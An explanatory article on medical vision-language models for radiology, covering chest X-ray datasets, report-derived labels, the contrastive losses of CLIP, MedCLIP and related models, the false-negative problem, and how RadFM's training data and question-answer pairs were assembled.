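# Medical vision-language models in radiology: how MedCLIP and RadFM work, and how far such models generalise

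## Medical images, reports and what it means to generalise

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes medical images and text together. Most such models learn from radiology, because hospital archives hold huge numbers of scans paired with radiologists' reports. Contrastive models, such as MedCLIP (2022), learn to match images with text. Generative models, such as RadFM (2023), take images and a prompt and write text word by word. Developers want both kinds to generalise, meaning to work on data they were not trained on, because the hospitals that adopt a model rarely supplied its training images. In *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Alfattni (2026) reviewed 111 publications and judged that evidence of reliable generalisation in real clinics was still limited.

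### What a radiologist sees and writes

A scan starts with another doctor's request, which gives a reason such as a persistent cough or the need to check a feeding tube's position. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes what follows at a hospital in Boston. The radiologist opens the images on a workstation, together with a short text on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and any earlier scans. They can change how pixel values map to shades of grey, put an old image beside the new one, and dictate the report to speech-recognition software while they look.

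The most important parts of a report for training are the findings, where the radiologist lists observations, and the impression, which summarises and interprets them. Radiologists do not use these headings consistently. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) sorted 187,711 Stanford reports into sections and found an impression in nearly all of them but a findings section in only 47,328.

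Reports therefore do not work well as captions. One report may cover several images, and it may depend on facts that none of them shows. For example, "unchanged since yesterday" makes sense only to someone who has yesterday's scan. In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) gave such sentences their own label and told users to replace or delete it before training, because a network could not learn it from the image.

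### X-ray, CT and MRI as data

In this field a modality is a type of medical image, and the three main radiology modalities give a network very different inputs.

An ordinary X-ray is a flat image of the shadows cast by everything between the X-ray tube and the detector. A chest X-ray measures roughly 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, and developers usually shrink it before feeding it to a network, often to 224 or 320 pixels a side. The heart casts a larger shadow when the beam enters from the front, as it usually does with patients too ill to stand, than when the beam enters from the back. Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on few front-entry images may mistake this larger shadow for an enlarged heart.

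CT (computed tomography) also uses X-rays, but the tube rotates around the patient and a computer reconstructs a stack of cross-sections that form a volume. The brightness of each point is calibrated to the Hounsfield scale, on which water is 0, air is −1,000, lung tissue is around −700 to −600, and dense bone is +500 or more. Scanner settings and injected contrast agents shift these values somewhat, but a given value means roughly the same thing in any hospital.

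MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) has no common brightness scale, because scanners can be configured in so many ways. It builds its volumes from magnetic fields and radio signals, and one examination usually contains several sequences, each a separate volume with its own contrast. According to *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), T1-weighted sequences bring out fat and anatomical detail, T2-weighted sequences bring out fluid and diseased tissue, and FLAIR sequences suppress the signal of the fluid around the brain so that damage near it stands out. *Image harmonization improves consistency of intra-rater delineations of MS lesions* explains that even two T1-weighted images from the same machine on different days will differ, and that simple rescaling generally does not correct this. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* reports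 typical brightness values above 300 in some public collections and close to zero in others, and a model can end up fitted to the brightness range of the collection it learned from.

### Reports as a cheap source of labels

A conventional classifier needs labelled images. Developers can pay members of the public to label everyday photographs, but Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *ChestX-ray8* that people without medical training cannot label chest X-rays. Radiologists had already written reports on every image in the archive, so Wang and colleagues wrote software that searched the reports for disease names and discarded negated and uncertain mentions.

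*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) refined the method. Its labeller finds each mention of 14 observations (12 kinds of abnormality, plus "support devices" and "no finding") in the impression, classifies the mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then merges the mentions into one label per observation. Suppose a report describes a diffuse pattern that could come from an infection or old scarring, and adds that there is no consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus). The labeller marks lung opacity as positive, pneumonia as uncertain and consolidation as negative. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting how reports are phrased. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" means that a collapsed lung is possible, but a naive rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would mark pneumothorax as negative.

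Labels of this kind cost almost nothing per image, but they record what the radiologist wrote, which often differs from what the image shows. Chambon and colleagues measured the difference with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a labeller finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. CheXbert, a later labeller, scored 0.93 on impressions when compared with radiologists' reading of the reports. The same labels scored 0.34 when compared with the findings of radiologists who had looked only at the images, and the best score from any labeller was 0.44. The test sets were small (339 and 154 studies), and the scoring counted every uncertain mention as positive and every omission as negative, which may widen the gap. Omissions are common; for example, the Stanford labels record no mention of a fracture for about 95% of images. Even so, the drop is large enough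 to be a reason to check whether the reference labels behind any test result came from reports or from people looking at the images.

VLMs can learn directly from the wording of reports. This avoids much of the labelling that de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for radiology*, count among the bottlenecks of clinical AI. It also preserves details that the 14 labels leave out, such as size, position and uncertainty.

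### Embeddings, tests and scores

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs should get similar embeddings. For example, the embeddings of two X-rays that show pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) should be closer to each other than to the embedding of a healthy chest X-ray. In a contrastive model, they should also be close to the embedding of the words "pleural effusion".

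In a zero-shot test, a model is tested on a task without training for it or worked examples. A contrastive model can be given an X-ray and the phrases "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and whichever phrase it places nearer to the image is taken as the answer. A generative model can answer a written question about the image, such as "Is there a fracture?", which is called visual question answering (VQA). "Zero-shot" describes only the task, so the images may well come from the same hospital as the training data.

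Two other procedures do involve training. For a linear probe, researchers freeze the encoder and fit a simple classifier to its embeddings, for instance on 1,000 X-rays with and without effusion. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings must hold the relevant information. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, for instance when a hospital continues training it on its own intensive-care X-rays. A good score after fine-tuning shows that the model adapts well to that hospital, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would have performed there before fine-tuning.

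The most common metric is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. A model with an AUC of 0.90 for pneumothorax ranks 90% of such pairs correctly, while guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC measures only ranking, a model with a high AUC at a new hospital can still raise too many false alarms there if it uses a cut-off chosen for the old hospital.

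### The public chest X-ray collections

Five collections recur in the research. Most of the sizes below come from the papers that introduced the collections, but the figures for ChestX-ray14 come from Bustos and colleagues, and the image count for OpenI comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Collection | Where the images come from | Images | Patients | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | Yes, in English |
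| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Only since 2024, as CheXpert Plus |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | No, labels only |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | over 160,000 | about 67,000 | Yes, excerpts in Spanish |
| OpenI, also called IU X-Ray | Hospitals in Indiana | 7,470 | about 4,000 | Yes, in English |

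Two features of this table affect much of the later evidence. Until 2024, MIMIC-CXR was the only large public collection of chest X-rays with English reports, so models trained on public data at that scale learned the habits of one Boston hospital. OpenI is too small for such training and serves mostly as a test set. The labels in the five collections are also less independent than they appear. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) notes that MIMIC-CXR's labels come partly from the CheXpert labeller. When researchers train on MIMIC-CXR and test on CheXpert, or the reverse, with report-derived labels, both sets can contain the same labeller's mistakes. Irvin and colleagues avoided this in their validation and test sets, 700 studies in all, by having radiologists label the images directly.

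Chest X-rays dominate public data partly because doctors order them more than any other imaging study. They are also convenient, because a single flat image suits standard networks and takes much less storage than a CT volume. Other modalities have smaller collections. The largest set of CT scans with reports listed in *CLIP in medical imaging* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has about 50,000 scans, and most of the 224 papers surveyed there are X-ray studies. For brain MRI, *ViBMR* (2026) is considered large with 3,649 patients. Chest X-ray collections are also still growing, and *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* adds 215,381 images from intensive-care patients in Aachen, Germany.

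### Four meanings of generalisation

Researchers who write that a model "generalises" may have any of four achievements in mind.

The most familiar kind of generalisation is to a new hospital, where scanners, patients and reporting habits all change at once. This change is called institution shift, and the patients alone can differ enormously. Wang and colleagues' software marked 77% of the images in the first NIH release as normal, while the CheXpert labeller gave "no finding" to only 9% of Stanford's studies. The two programs define normality differently, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained small image classifiers on NIH labels and tested them on CheXpert, the Stanford collection. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.82 with an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and 0.87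 with one pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays. Further training of the encoder's last block on NIH data raised these to 0.85 and 0.88. These are point estimates without error bars, so the differences between them deserve less weight than their general level. A model can fail at a new hospital because it has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to the disease, such as the look of a particular scanner's images.

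A new modality or body region is a bigger change. In a standing patient's X-ray, the fluid of a pleural effusion collects at the bottom of the chest, and its upper edge curves up along the chest wall. If the patient lies down, the curve disappears and that side of the chest looks hazier. On CT, the same fluid appears as a pool with a density close to that of water. A model that learned to identify effusions by the curve has no obvious way to recognise the pool, even if the hospital and the disease stay the same.

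The task can change even when the images stay the same. A classifier with CheXpert's 14 labels can report that an X-ray shows a support device, but not whether the tip of a feeding tube is in the stomach or a lung, which is often what the doctor asked.

The last meaning of "generalise" concerns combining evidence from several fields about one patient. Bustos and colleagues use pneumonia to explain why an image may not settle a diagnosis. A patch of filled air spaces on an X-ray has many possible causes, including heart-related fluid and respiratory distress. If the patient also has a fever, a cough, a raised white cell count and crackling sounds over the same spot, the cause is almost certainly pneumonia. Lung cancer calls for a wider range of evidence from scans, microscope slides of the tumour and genetic tests.

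### Transfer and reasoning

Cross-domain transfer means using a skill learned in one modality, body region or specialty in another. Cross-domain reasoning means combining findings from several modalities or specialties into one conclusion about a patient. The two are easy to confuse because the same models are supposed to do both, and because "multimodal" can describe both a model trained on images and reports and one that weighs a scan against a blood test. Alfattni separates them by when the information enters. A report used to supervise training helps the model form reusable embeddings, while a patient's history supplied at the time of diagnosis is evidence about that patient. A model could read X-rays, CT scans and slides equally well, one at a time, but be unable to detect that they contradict each other. A system built to combine CT, pathology and genetics for lung cancer might do so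 well and still be useless on a liver ultrasound.

Good performance on one test is weak evidence of good performance on another, even a closely related one. Bouaziz and colleagues started from the chest X-ray encoder behind the classification AUC of 0.87 and trained a contrastive model on PadChest. They then tested whether it could find the text paired with each OpenI image among 6,800 entries. The right entry was in the top ten for 0.22% of images, against 0.15% by chance. The test was harsh because it accepted only the exact partner, although many reports use the same words. The model also did poorly on PadChest (0.26%, against 0.07% by chance), so the change of hospital alone cannot explain the failure.

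Cross-domain reasoning is also harder to test fairly. If the inputs include the final radiology report, the model can copy the diagnosis from it. A higher score than an image-only model does not show that the model combines images with other information, because the other information alone might account for the higher score. Alfattni asks for three versions of each system to be tested on the same patients: one with images alone, one with the other information alone, and one with both.

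## How contrastive models are trained: MedCLIP

Contrastive models learn by working out which text in a batch belongs to which image. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to X-rays and their reports in a model called ConVIRT. OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a simplified version of ConVIRT trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. MedCLIP also learns by matching images to texts, but it changes which texts count as correct matches.

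### The loss of ConVIRT and CLIP

A training batch contains $N$ image-text pairs. Image $i$ has the embedding $v_i$, and text $i$ has the embedding $u_i$, which is of the same length. The model compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, written $\langle v,u\rangle$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each image, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

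$$\ell_i^{\,v\to u} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i,u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i,u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

The fraction, called a softmax, converts the $N$ similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is small when the image's own text gets most of the probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.5 to its own report and of 0.4 and 0.3 to two others. At a temperature of 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the probabilities are about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04, and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. A second loss uses the same formula to match each text to its image. CLIP averages the two losses, while ConVIRT can weight one more than the other.

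ConVIRT's chest model was trained on about 217,000 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR, with a sentence drawn at random from the report each time its image was used. CLIP used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 non-matching ones.

Matching images with captions is easier than writing captions. CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict captions word by word, as a generative model does. A simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained, but not their order, learned to recognise everyday objects three times as fast. When they replaced that prediction with matching, training became another four times as efficient.

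One embedding for a whole X-ray may underrepresent a small finding. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *GLoRIA*, therefore added a second matching exercise, between words and regions of the image:

1. The image encoder produces an embedding for each region, and the text encoder produces one for each word. The text encoder splits rare words into fragments ("cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart, becomes "car", "dio", "mega" and "ly"), so GLoRIA averages the fragments to get the word back.
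2. For each word, the model computes the similarity to every region and turns these similarities into weights with a softmax. For "pneumothorax", most of the weight should fall where the lung has collapsed.
3. The model averages the region embeddings using these weights, and compares the result with the word.
4. It pools the comparisons for all the words into one score for the image and report, then applies the contrastive loss to the scores across the batch.

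GLoRIA trains on the sum of this local loss and the ordinary one. Nobody has to mark regions by hand, because the model learns the weights as it trains to tell reports apart.

### False negatives

ConVIRT, CLIP and GLoRIA all treat an image and a text from different pairs as a mismatch. For internet captions this is nearly always right, since few would fit another photograph. Radiology reports are much more alike. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, found 15,829 reports in the MIMIC-CXR training data that consisted only of the sentence "No acute cardiopulmonary process". If two of these are in the same batch, the loss pushes each image away from a text identical to its own. A pair treated as a mismatch even though the text is true of the image is called a false negative.

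Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, counted false negatives in 1,000 sampled MIMIC-CXR batches of 128 pairs. For a sentence meaning "no lung opacity", an average of 85 of the 127 other images were false negatives, compared with about 14 for "lung opacity" and about two for the rare finding "fracture". They identified findings by applying a labeller to the reports, so its errors affect the counts, but these errors could hardly explain 85 out of 127.

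Their explanation of the damage starts with the loss. At each step, training moves an image's score for each text in proportion to the target minus the model's current probability. CLIP's target is 1 for the image's own text and 0 for the rest. If $m$ texts in the batch are equally true of the image, a model that uses only medical content must score them equally. It can then give the image's own text a probability of at most $1/m$, so its loss cannot fall below $\log m$. The same limit applies when matching a text to images. For "no lung opacity" in a batch of 128, random guessing gives a loss of about 4.85, and perfect matching on medical content lowers it only to about 4.45. The loss can fall further only if the model uses cues that identify the individual patient or report, such as a marker on the film or a radiologist's favourite phrase, so training rewards these shortcuts.

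Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained standard CLIP models on 60,000 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. With whole reports as the text, the average zero-shot AUC for 14 labels peaked at 0.66 and then fell to 0.60, although the training loss kept falling. The performance of a conventional classifier with the same image network did not decline, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. The CLIP model's accuracy in locating cardiomegaly on the image also fell, from 39% at the AUC peak to 21% at the end of training, as its response shifted from the heart towards markers and medical devices.

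Larger batches made the results worse. CLIP benefits from very large batches because they provide more mismatched pairs to learn from, but in radiology they also contain more false negatives. With 1,024 pairs per batch, the standard models stayed close to chance throughout training. Gao and colleagues reproduced both failures with artificial pictures of cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, paired with texts that listed the objects' colours, sizes and materials. The data contained no anatomy or medical jargon, so overlap between descriptions is enough to cause the failures.

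### How MedCLIP prepares its data

*MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was designed to remove false negatives and to use data that ConVIRT and GLoRIA could not. CheXpert's images, for example, could not be paired with their reports because the reports were not yet public. MedCLIP addresses both problems by training on how similar the findings in an image and a report are, rather than on which report came with which image.

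MedCLIP's text encoder is BioClinicalBERT, a language model already trained on clinical text. Its image encoder is either a Swin Transformer or the older ResNet-50, and the Swin version starts from weights learned on everyday photographs. A final layer in each encoder produces an embedding of 512 numbers. The software pads each X-ray to a square and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels.

To prepare the text, the developers joined the findings and impression of each MIMIC-CXR report, split them into sentences and dropped sentences of fewer than three words. They then ran MetaMap, a program that finds medical terms in text and links them to a standard vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System. MedCLIP keeps 14 types of entity, the same as CheXpert's 14 observations. Each sentence thus gets a label vector, a list of 14 zeros and ones. MetaMap also maps the images' diagnosis labels to these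 types, so each image gets a label vector too.

Once images and sentences have label vectors, any image can be compared with any sentence. Suppose that a developer has $n$ image-text pairs, $m$ further images with labels and $h$ further sentences. ConVIRT could train on the $n$ pairs alone. MedCLIP can draw on

$$(n+m)\times(n+h)$$

combinations. With two pairs, three extra images and three extra sentences, that is 25 instead of two. In the actual training data, MIMIC-CXR supplied about 377,000 images and 201,000 reports, and CheXpert supplied another 223,000 images. Even if each report counted as a single text, this would make about 120 billion combinations.

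That figure overstates how much data the model learns from. The combinations contain no new images or sentences, and CheXpert adds 223,000 images with 14 labels each. Training also used less than 1% of the possible combinations. It made ten passes through about 570,000 images, with each image compared with a batch of 100 sentences, for a total of about 570 million comparisons. This took eight hours on one consumer graphics card.

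### The semantic matching loss

For image $i$ and sentence $j$, with label vectors $l_i$ and $l_j$, MedCLIP computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ and turns it into a target $y_{ij}$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{l_i\cdot l_j}{\lVert l_i\rVert\,\lVert l_j\rVert},\qquad y_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

The model's own prediction $\hat y_{ij}$ is the same softmax that CLIP uses, computed from the cosine similarities of the embeddings with a temperature that starts at 0.07. The semantic matching loss measures how far the predictions are from the targets:

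$$\mathcal{L}^{\,v\to t}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} y_{ij}\log \hat y_{ij}$$

As in CLIP, MedCLIP averages this with the mirror-image loss from text to image.

Suppose an X-ray has the labels edema (here, fluid in the lung tissue) and pleural effusion, and the batch contains three sentences. The first has only the label effusion. Its vector shares one entry with the image's vector, so the similarity is 1/√2, or 0.71. The other two similarities are calculated the same way. For comparison, the table includes the targets CLIP would use if the sentence about edema and effusion came from the image's own report.

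| Labels of the sentence | Similarity to the image's labels | CLIP's target | MedCLIP's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Edema and effusion | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| No finding | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Early in training, the model gives each of the three sentences a probability of about a third. CLIP's loss would push the image equally hard away from "effusion" and "no finding", even though the patient has an effusion. MedCLIP's loss pulls the image towards "edema and effusion", very slightly towards "effusion", and away from "no finding".

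However, "no finding" still gets a target of 0.17 although it contradicts the image, because the published equations use a temperature for the predictions but none for the targets. Since $s$ runs only from 0 to 1, no sentence's target can be more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as large as another's. In a batch of 100 with one perfect match and 99 unrelated sentences, the match gets a target of 2.7% and each of the others gets almost 1%. At the starting temperature, the loss is lowest when the image's embedding is only 0.07 closer in cosine similarity to the perfect match than to an unrelated sentence. A larger gap raises the loss, so training reduces it.

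If the targets were also sharpened with a temperature of 0.07, the three sentences would get about 0.015, 0.985 and 0, and "effusion" would again count as almost entirely wrong. The flat targets also keep the sentences in the right order, as classification requires. They evidently did not prevent MedCLIP from learning, since it beat CLIP, ConVIRT and GLoRIA in its developers' zero-shot tests. For their own model, Ko and Park compromised by setting the target to zero for any similarity below a threshold, because they found that sharing weight with barely similar texts adds noise.

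Because they are based on the cosine, MedCLIP's targets also don't distinguish an incomplete sentence from a partly false one, although a radiologist would accept the first and correct the second. For example, an image with edema and effusion has a similarity of 0.71 to the sentence "effusion", which is true but incomplete. An image with effusion alone has the same similarity to "edema and effusion", which is partly false.

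### Limits that follow from the design

Two X-rays with the same label vector have the same targets in MedCLIP's loss. A small effusion on the left and a large one on the right have the same vector, as do two X-rays that differ only in where the tip of a feeding tube lies. Reports describe such differences, and ConVIRT's loss gives a model some incentive to learn them because they help to identify the right report. MedCLIP's loss gives no such incentive, because it has no term for whether a sentence came from the image's own report. A precise description of a patient's effusion therefore has the same target as any other sentence with the label effusion.

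The model can still give the two X-rays different embeddings. Gao and colleagues note that coarse label lists in their own method remove the incentive to separate two cases without forcing them together, though this may lose information that finer tasks need. MedCLIP's encoders may also retain some of what they learned in earlier training.

Training gives the model no direct signal about findings outside the list. The example sentence on MedCLIP's PyPI download page mentions overinflated lungs and emphysema, neither of which is on the list. If a sentence mentions none of the 14 types, its label vector is all zeros, and the published similarity formula is undefined. A model might still learn something about emphysema indirectly, for instance from sentences that mention it alongside a listed finding, but the loss doesn't measure whether it has.

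The developers found a partial way around this when they tested MedCLIP on COVID-19, which was absent from its training images. In the prompt, they described the disease by its usual appearance, as patchy opacity or consolidation towards the edges and the middle and lower parts of the lungs. Opacity and consolidation are on the list, so the model had been trained on them, but the list doesn't cover their location in the lungs.

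Errors in the labels cause errors in the targets. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction sometimes misses negation and uncertainty. If it labels "no effusion" as effusion, the sentence becomes a perfect match for images whose only finding is an effusion.

All of MedCLIP's training images are chest X-rays from two hospitals, the sources of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. A text encoder trained on clinical notes may encode the meaning of "liver lesion", but this training included no CT or MRI scans, so MedCLIP's image encoder was not trained to match them with text.

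### Testing the loss separately

When MedCLIP beats ConVIRT, the cause could be the new loss, the extra images or the newer image encoder. To isolate the effect of the loss, Gao and colleagues trained models with several different losses but the same encoders, settings and 60,000 MIMIC-CXR images. For MedCLIP's loss, they used single sentences as the texts, so the closest comparison is with standard CLIP trained on single sentences. The last row shows their own method, CorLIP, in the version they recommend as a default.

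| Loss (trained on sentences) | MIMIC-CXR, AUC | CheXpert, AUC | VinDr, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.682 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
| MedCLIP | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.828 |
| CorLIP | 0.758 | 0.866 | 0.873 |

MedCLIP's loss brought a large gain on data from the hospital used for training, and prevented most of the decline late in training. It brought no gain on CheXpert or on VinDr, a collection with 28 classes labelled by radiologists. One likely reason is that MIMIC-CXR's report-derived labels resemble those that shape MedCLIP's targets, so a model can score well partly by learning how the labeller assigns labels. This experiment did not test MedCLIP's other main idea, because it left out the additional images without reports.

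CorLIP matches a sentence to an image if everything the sentence asserts is true of the image, according to the image's report. In the example above, "effusion" and "edema and effusion" are both true, so each would get a target of 0.5 and "no finding" would get 0. For an image with effusion alone, "edema and effusion" would get 0. The recommended version uses 30 findings and distinguishes left from right. A version with 13 of the CheXpert labels did better on MIMIC-CXR (0.816) but worse on CheXpert and VinDr. The two versions also use different software to read the reports, so the finer list may not be the only reason for these differences. If a sentence contains no listed finding, CorLIP still matches it to the image it came with, whereas MedCLIP does not.

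Other researchers have avoided a fixed list. *FaNe* (2025) compares the embeddings of whole reports and treats sufficiently similar ones as matches. This can cover findings that no list includes, but it relies on a language model's embeddings to identify similar reports. *SCCL-DT* (2026) more cautiously removes suspected false negatives from the loss without treating them as matches. *SentZero* (2026) leaves them in the loss as wrong answers and adds a term that pulls the best-fitting patches of the image towards the sentence.

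*Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) argues that false negatives are a problem in 3D scans such as CT as well as in chest X-rays. In CT tests by Gao and colleagues, training on single sentences instead of whole reports raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.76, and correcting the targets raised it further to 0.79.

### Classification by prompt

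For zero-shot classification, CLIP's developers write a short text, or prompt, for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The model picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Developers often write several prompts for each class and average their embeddings, so that the result depends less on one phrasing.

Medical prompts need medical detail, so Huang and colleagues asked a radiologist for the possible subtypes, severities and locations of each condition, and combined these at random into prompts for GLoRIA. The MedCLIP package contains a similar prompt generator for five findings. Its PyPI page lists scores for a sample X-ray of 0.52 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), 0.46 for pleural effusion, 0.41 for cardiomegaly, 0.28 for consolidation and 0.24 for edema. Atelectasis is the answer if the task is to choose one of the five. But the scores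 are not probabilities (they add up to 1.91), and they are not enough to determine whether the patient also has an effusion.

According to *Bi-MCQ* (2026), the yes-or-no test with paired prompts, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", comes from CheXzero, a CLIP-style model for chest X-rays. The test works only if the text encoder gives the two phrases clearly different embeddings, even though they differ by one word. Ko and Park note that CLIP-style models often treat text as an unordered bag of words, so "no" may have too little effect on the embedding.

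Classification by prompt needs text embeddings that align with the image embeddings, as well as good image features. A linear probe learns from labelled examples where effusions lie among the image embeddings, so it can succeed wherever they are. Classification by prompt uses no labelled examples, so the prompt's text embedding must already point in the right direction. If the same rotation were applied to all of a model's image embeddings but not to its text embeddings, the distances between images would stay the same, and a newly fitted linear probe would do as well as before. However, the prompts would now point in the wrong directions, and zero-shot classification could fail completely.

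Real models show milder versions of this gap. On most of the collections used to test CLIP, its zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points below that of a linear probe on the same image features. A poor zero-shot score at a new hospital may therefore mean that the image encoder works poorly on images from the new scanners, or that the prompts do not fit. Better phrasing and averaging over 80 prompts raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, by almost five percentage points with no change to the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues give MedCLIP's dependence on good prompts as one reason it was not ready for practical use.

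## How generative models are trained: RadFM

The false negatives of contrastive training cannot arise in generative training, because it does not compare an image with the other texts in the batch. RadFM, a generative model from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers X-rays, CT, MRI and other scans. In *Towards Generalist Foundation Model for Radiology by Leveraging Web-scale 2D&3D Medical Data*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present it as the first model of its kind to handle both 2D and 3D radiology images. The details below come from their preprint; *Nature Communications* published a later version in August 2025.

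### Image encoder, connector and language model

Most generative medical models chain three networks together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDGPT-OSS*, describe the pattern in their own model:

1. An image encoder divides the image into patches and produces an embedding for each.
2. A connector converts these embeddings into the kind that the language model uses for text.
3. A language model takes the converted embeddings together with the user's words and writes the answer.

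Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have an embedding for each token in their vocabulary. The connector's outputs have the same length as these embeddings, so the language model can process them as image tokens in the same sequence as the text. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every text token that could come next, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

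Connectors differ mainly in how many image tokens they produce. MedGPT-oss converts patch embeddings directly with a small two-layer network. RadFM's connector produces the same number of tokens for every scan, so an X-ray and a CT volume take up equal space in the sequence. Citing earlier work, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues decided against a fixed number because they expected it to lose information about where things are in the image.

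### The training data

Wu and colleagues assembled MedMD, a collection of about 15.5 million 2D images and far fewer 3D scans. They trained RadFM on all of MedMD and then on RadMD, a subset they put at 3 million radiology image-text pairs. The table groups the parts by source and leaves out two small sets of questions. Some rows count images and others count image-text pairs.

| Part | Text that comes with the images | In MedMD | In RadMD |
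|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-Inline | Sentences from research papers that refer to a figure | 11 million | 0 |
| PMC-OA | Figure captions from research papers | 1.65 million | 0 |
| PMC-VQA | Questions and answers from such captions | 413,000 | 413,000 |
| PMC-CaseReport | Questions and answers from published case reports | 1.1 million | 438,000 |
| Diagnosis collections, mostly chest X-rays | Disease labels | 492,000 | 491,000 |
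| MIMIC-CXR | Radiology reports | 227,000 | 227,000 |
| Radiopaedia cases | Captions, questions, scan types and typical signs of disease | 615,000 | 477,000 |
| MedPix cases | Captions, findings and diagnoses | 153,000 | 153,000 |

The RadMD entries add up to about 2.2 million, perhaps because one pair can include several images.

PMC-Inline comes from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Wu and colleagues used software to find phrases such as "as shown in Fig. 2" and link the figure to that point in the text. The result resembles a doctor's notes with scans inserted, but papers are written differently from clinical reports, so the team excluded PMC-Inline and PMC-OA from RadMD.

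The RadFM researchers also removed images from outside radiology. They dropped many questions and phrases about the patient's age or the size of a structure, because the data lacked the background information and pixel spacing needed to determine them. From the case reports, they removed some questions that could be answered from the accompanying text alone.

RadFM's diagnosis datasets balance normal and abnormal cases because generative models are sensitive to imbalance. A model can't learn from balanced data how rare a disease is, so it may answer "yes" too often in a hospital where few patients have the disease. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

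Much of RadMD still comes indirectly from research papers. Two of its datasets, PMC-VQA and PMC-CaseReport, are derived from papers and together make up 38% of the listed entries. RadMD covers more than 5,000 diseases, but only 876 have more than 100 images.

The diagnosis collections used to train RadFM include NIH ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and OpenI. RadFM was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, so PadChest is the only one of the five public chest X-ray collections described earlier that was not in its training data. A good score on any of the other four is therefore not evidence that RadFM works at an unfamiliar hospital.

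Wu and colleagues first counted 180,000 3D scans in MedMD, equivalent to 7 million slices, whereas *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gives 500,000. By either count, 3D scans make up only 1% to 3% of the dataset, and the developers list this shortage among RadFM's limitations. Most of the 3D scans come from Radiopaedia, a website where doctors upload cases. They tend to choose instructive ones, so ordinary and normal scans are probably underrepresented.

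### Turning labels and captions into questions

RadFM was meant to answer questions, but most of the source material contained none. For the diagnosis collections, the developers used templates to write questions and answers. Some questions asked whether the patient had a particular disease, and the label determined whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Others asked for a diagnosis, and the answer listed every disease with a positive label.

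RadFM's developers used OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn captions and case reports into questions and answers. It wrote those in PMC-VQA, PMC-CaseReport and part of the Radiopaedia data, which together account for almost half of the listed entries in RadMD.

ChatGPT had the text but not the images. The prompt for the Radiopaedia cases stated this and instructed ChatGPT to write at least two or three questions and answers about visual aspects of the image. It also instructed ChatGPT to present the information as if it came from the image, avoid words such as "report" and "mentioned", and leave out numbers and names that might reveal the real source.

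A sample conversation in the prompt breaks these rules. It is based on a report of an elbow fracture with a gap of less than 2 mm, and one of its questions is about the size of the gap. The answer to another question is that people usually get such fractures by falling on an outstretched arm, which no scan shows.

This method produces questions easily, but it cannot ensure that the image contains the answer. A caption may mention a finding from a different scan or a fact from the patient's history, and ChatGPT could not check whether the image showed it.

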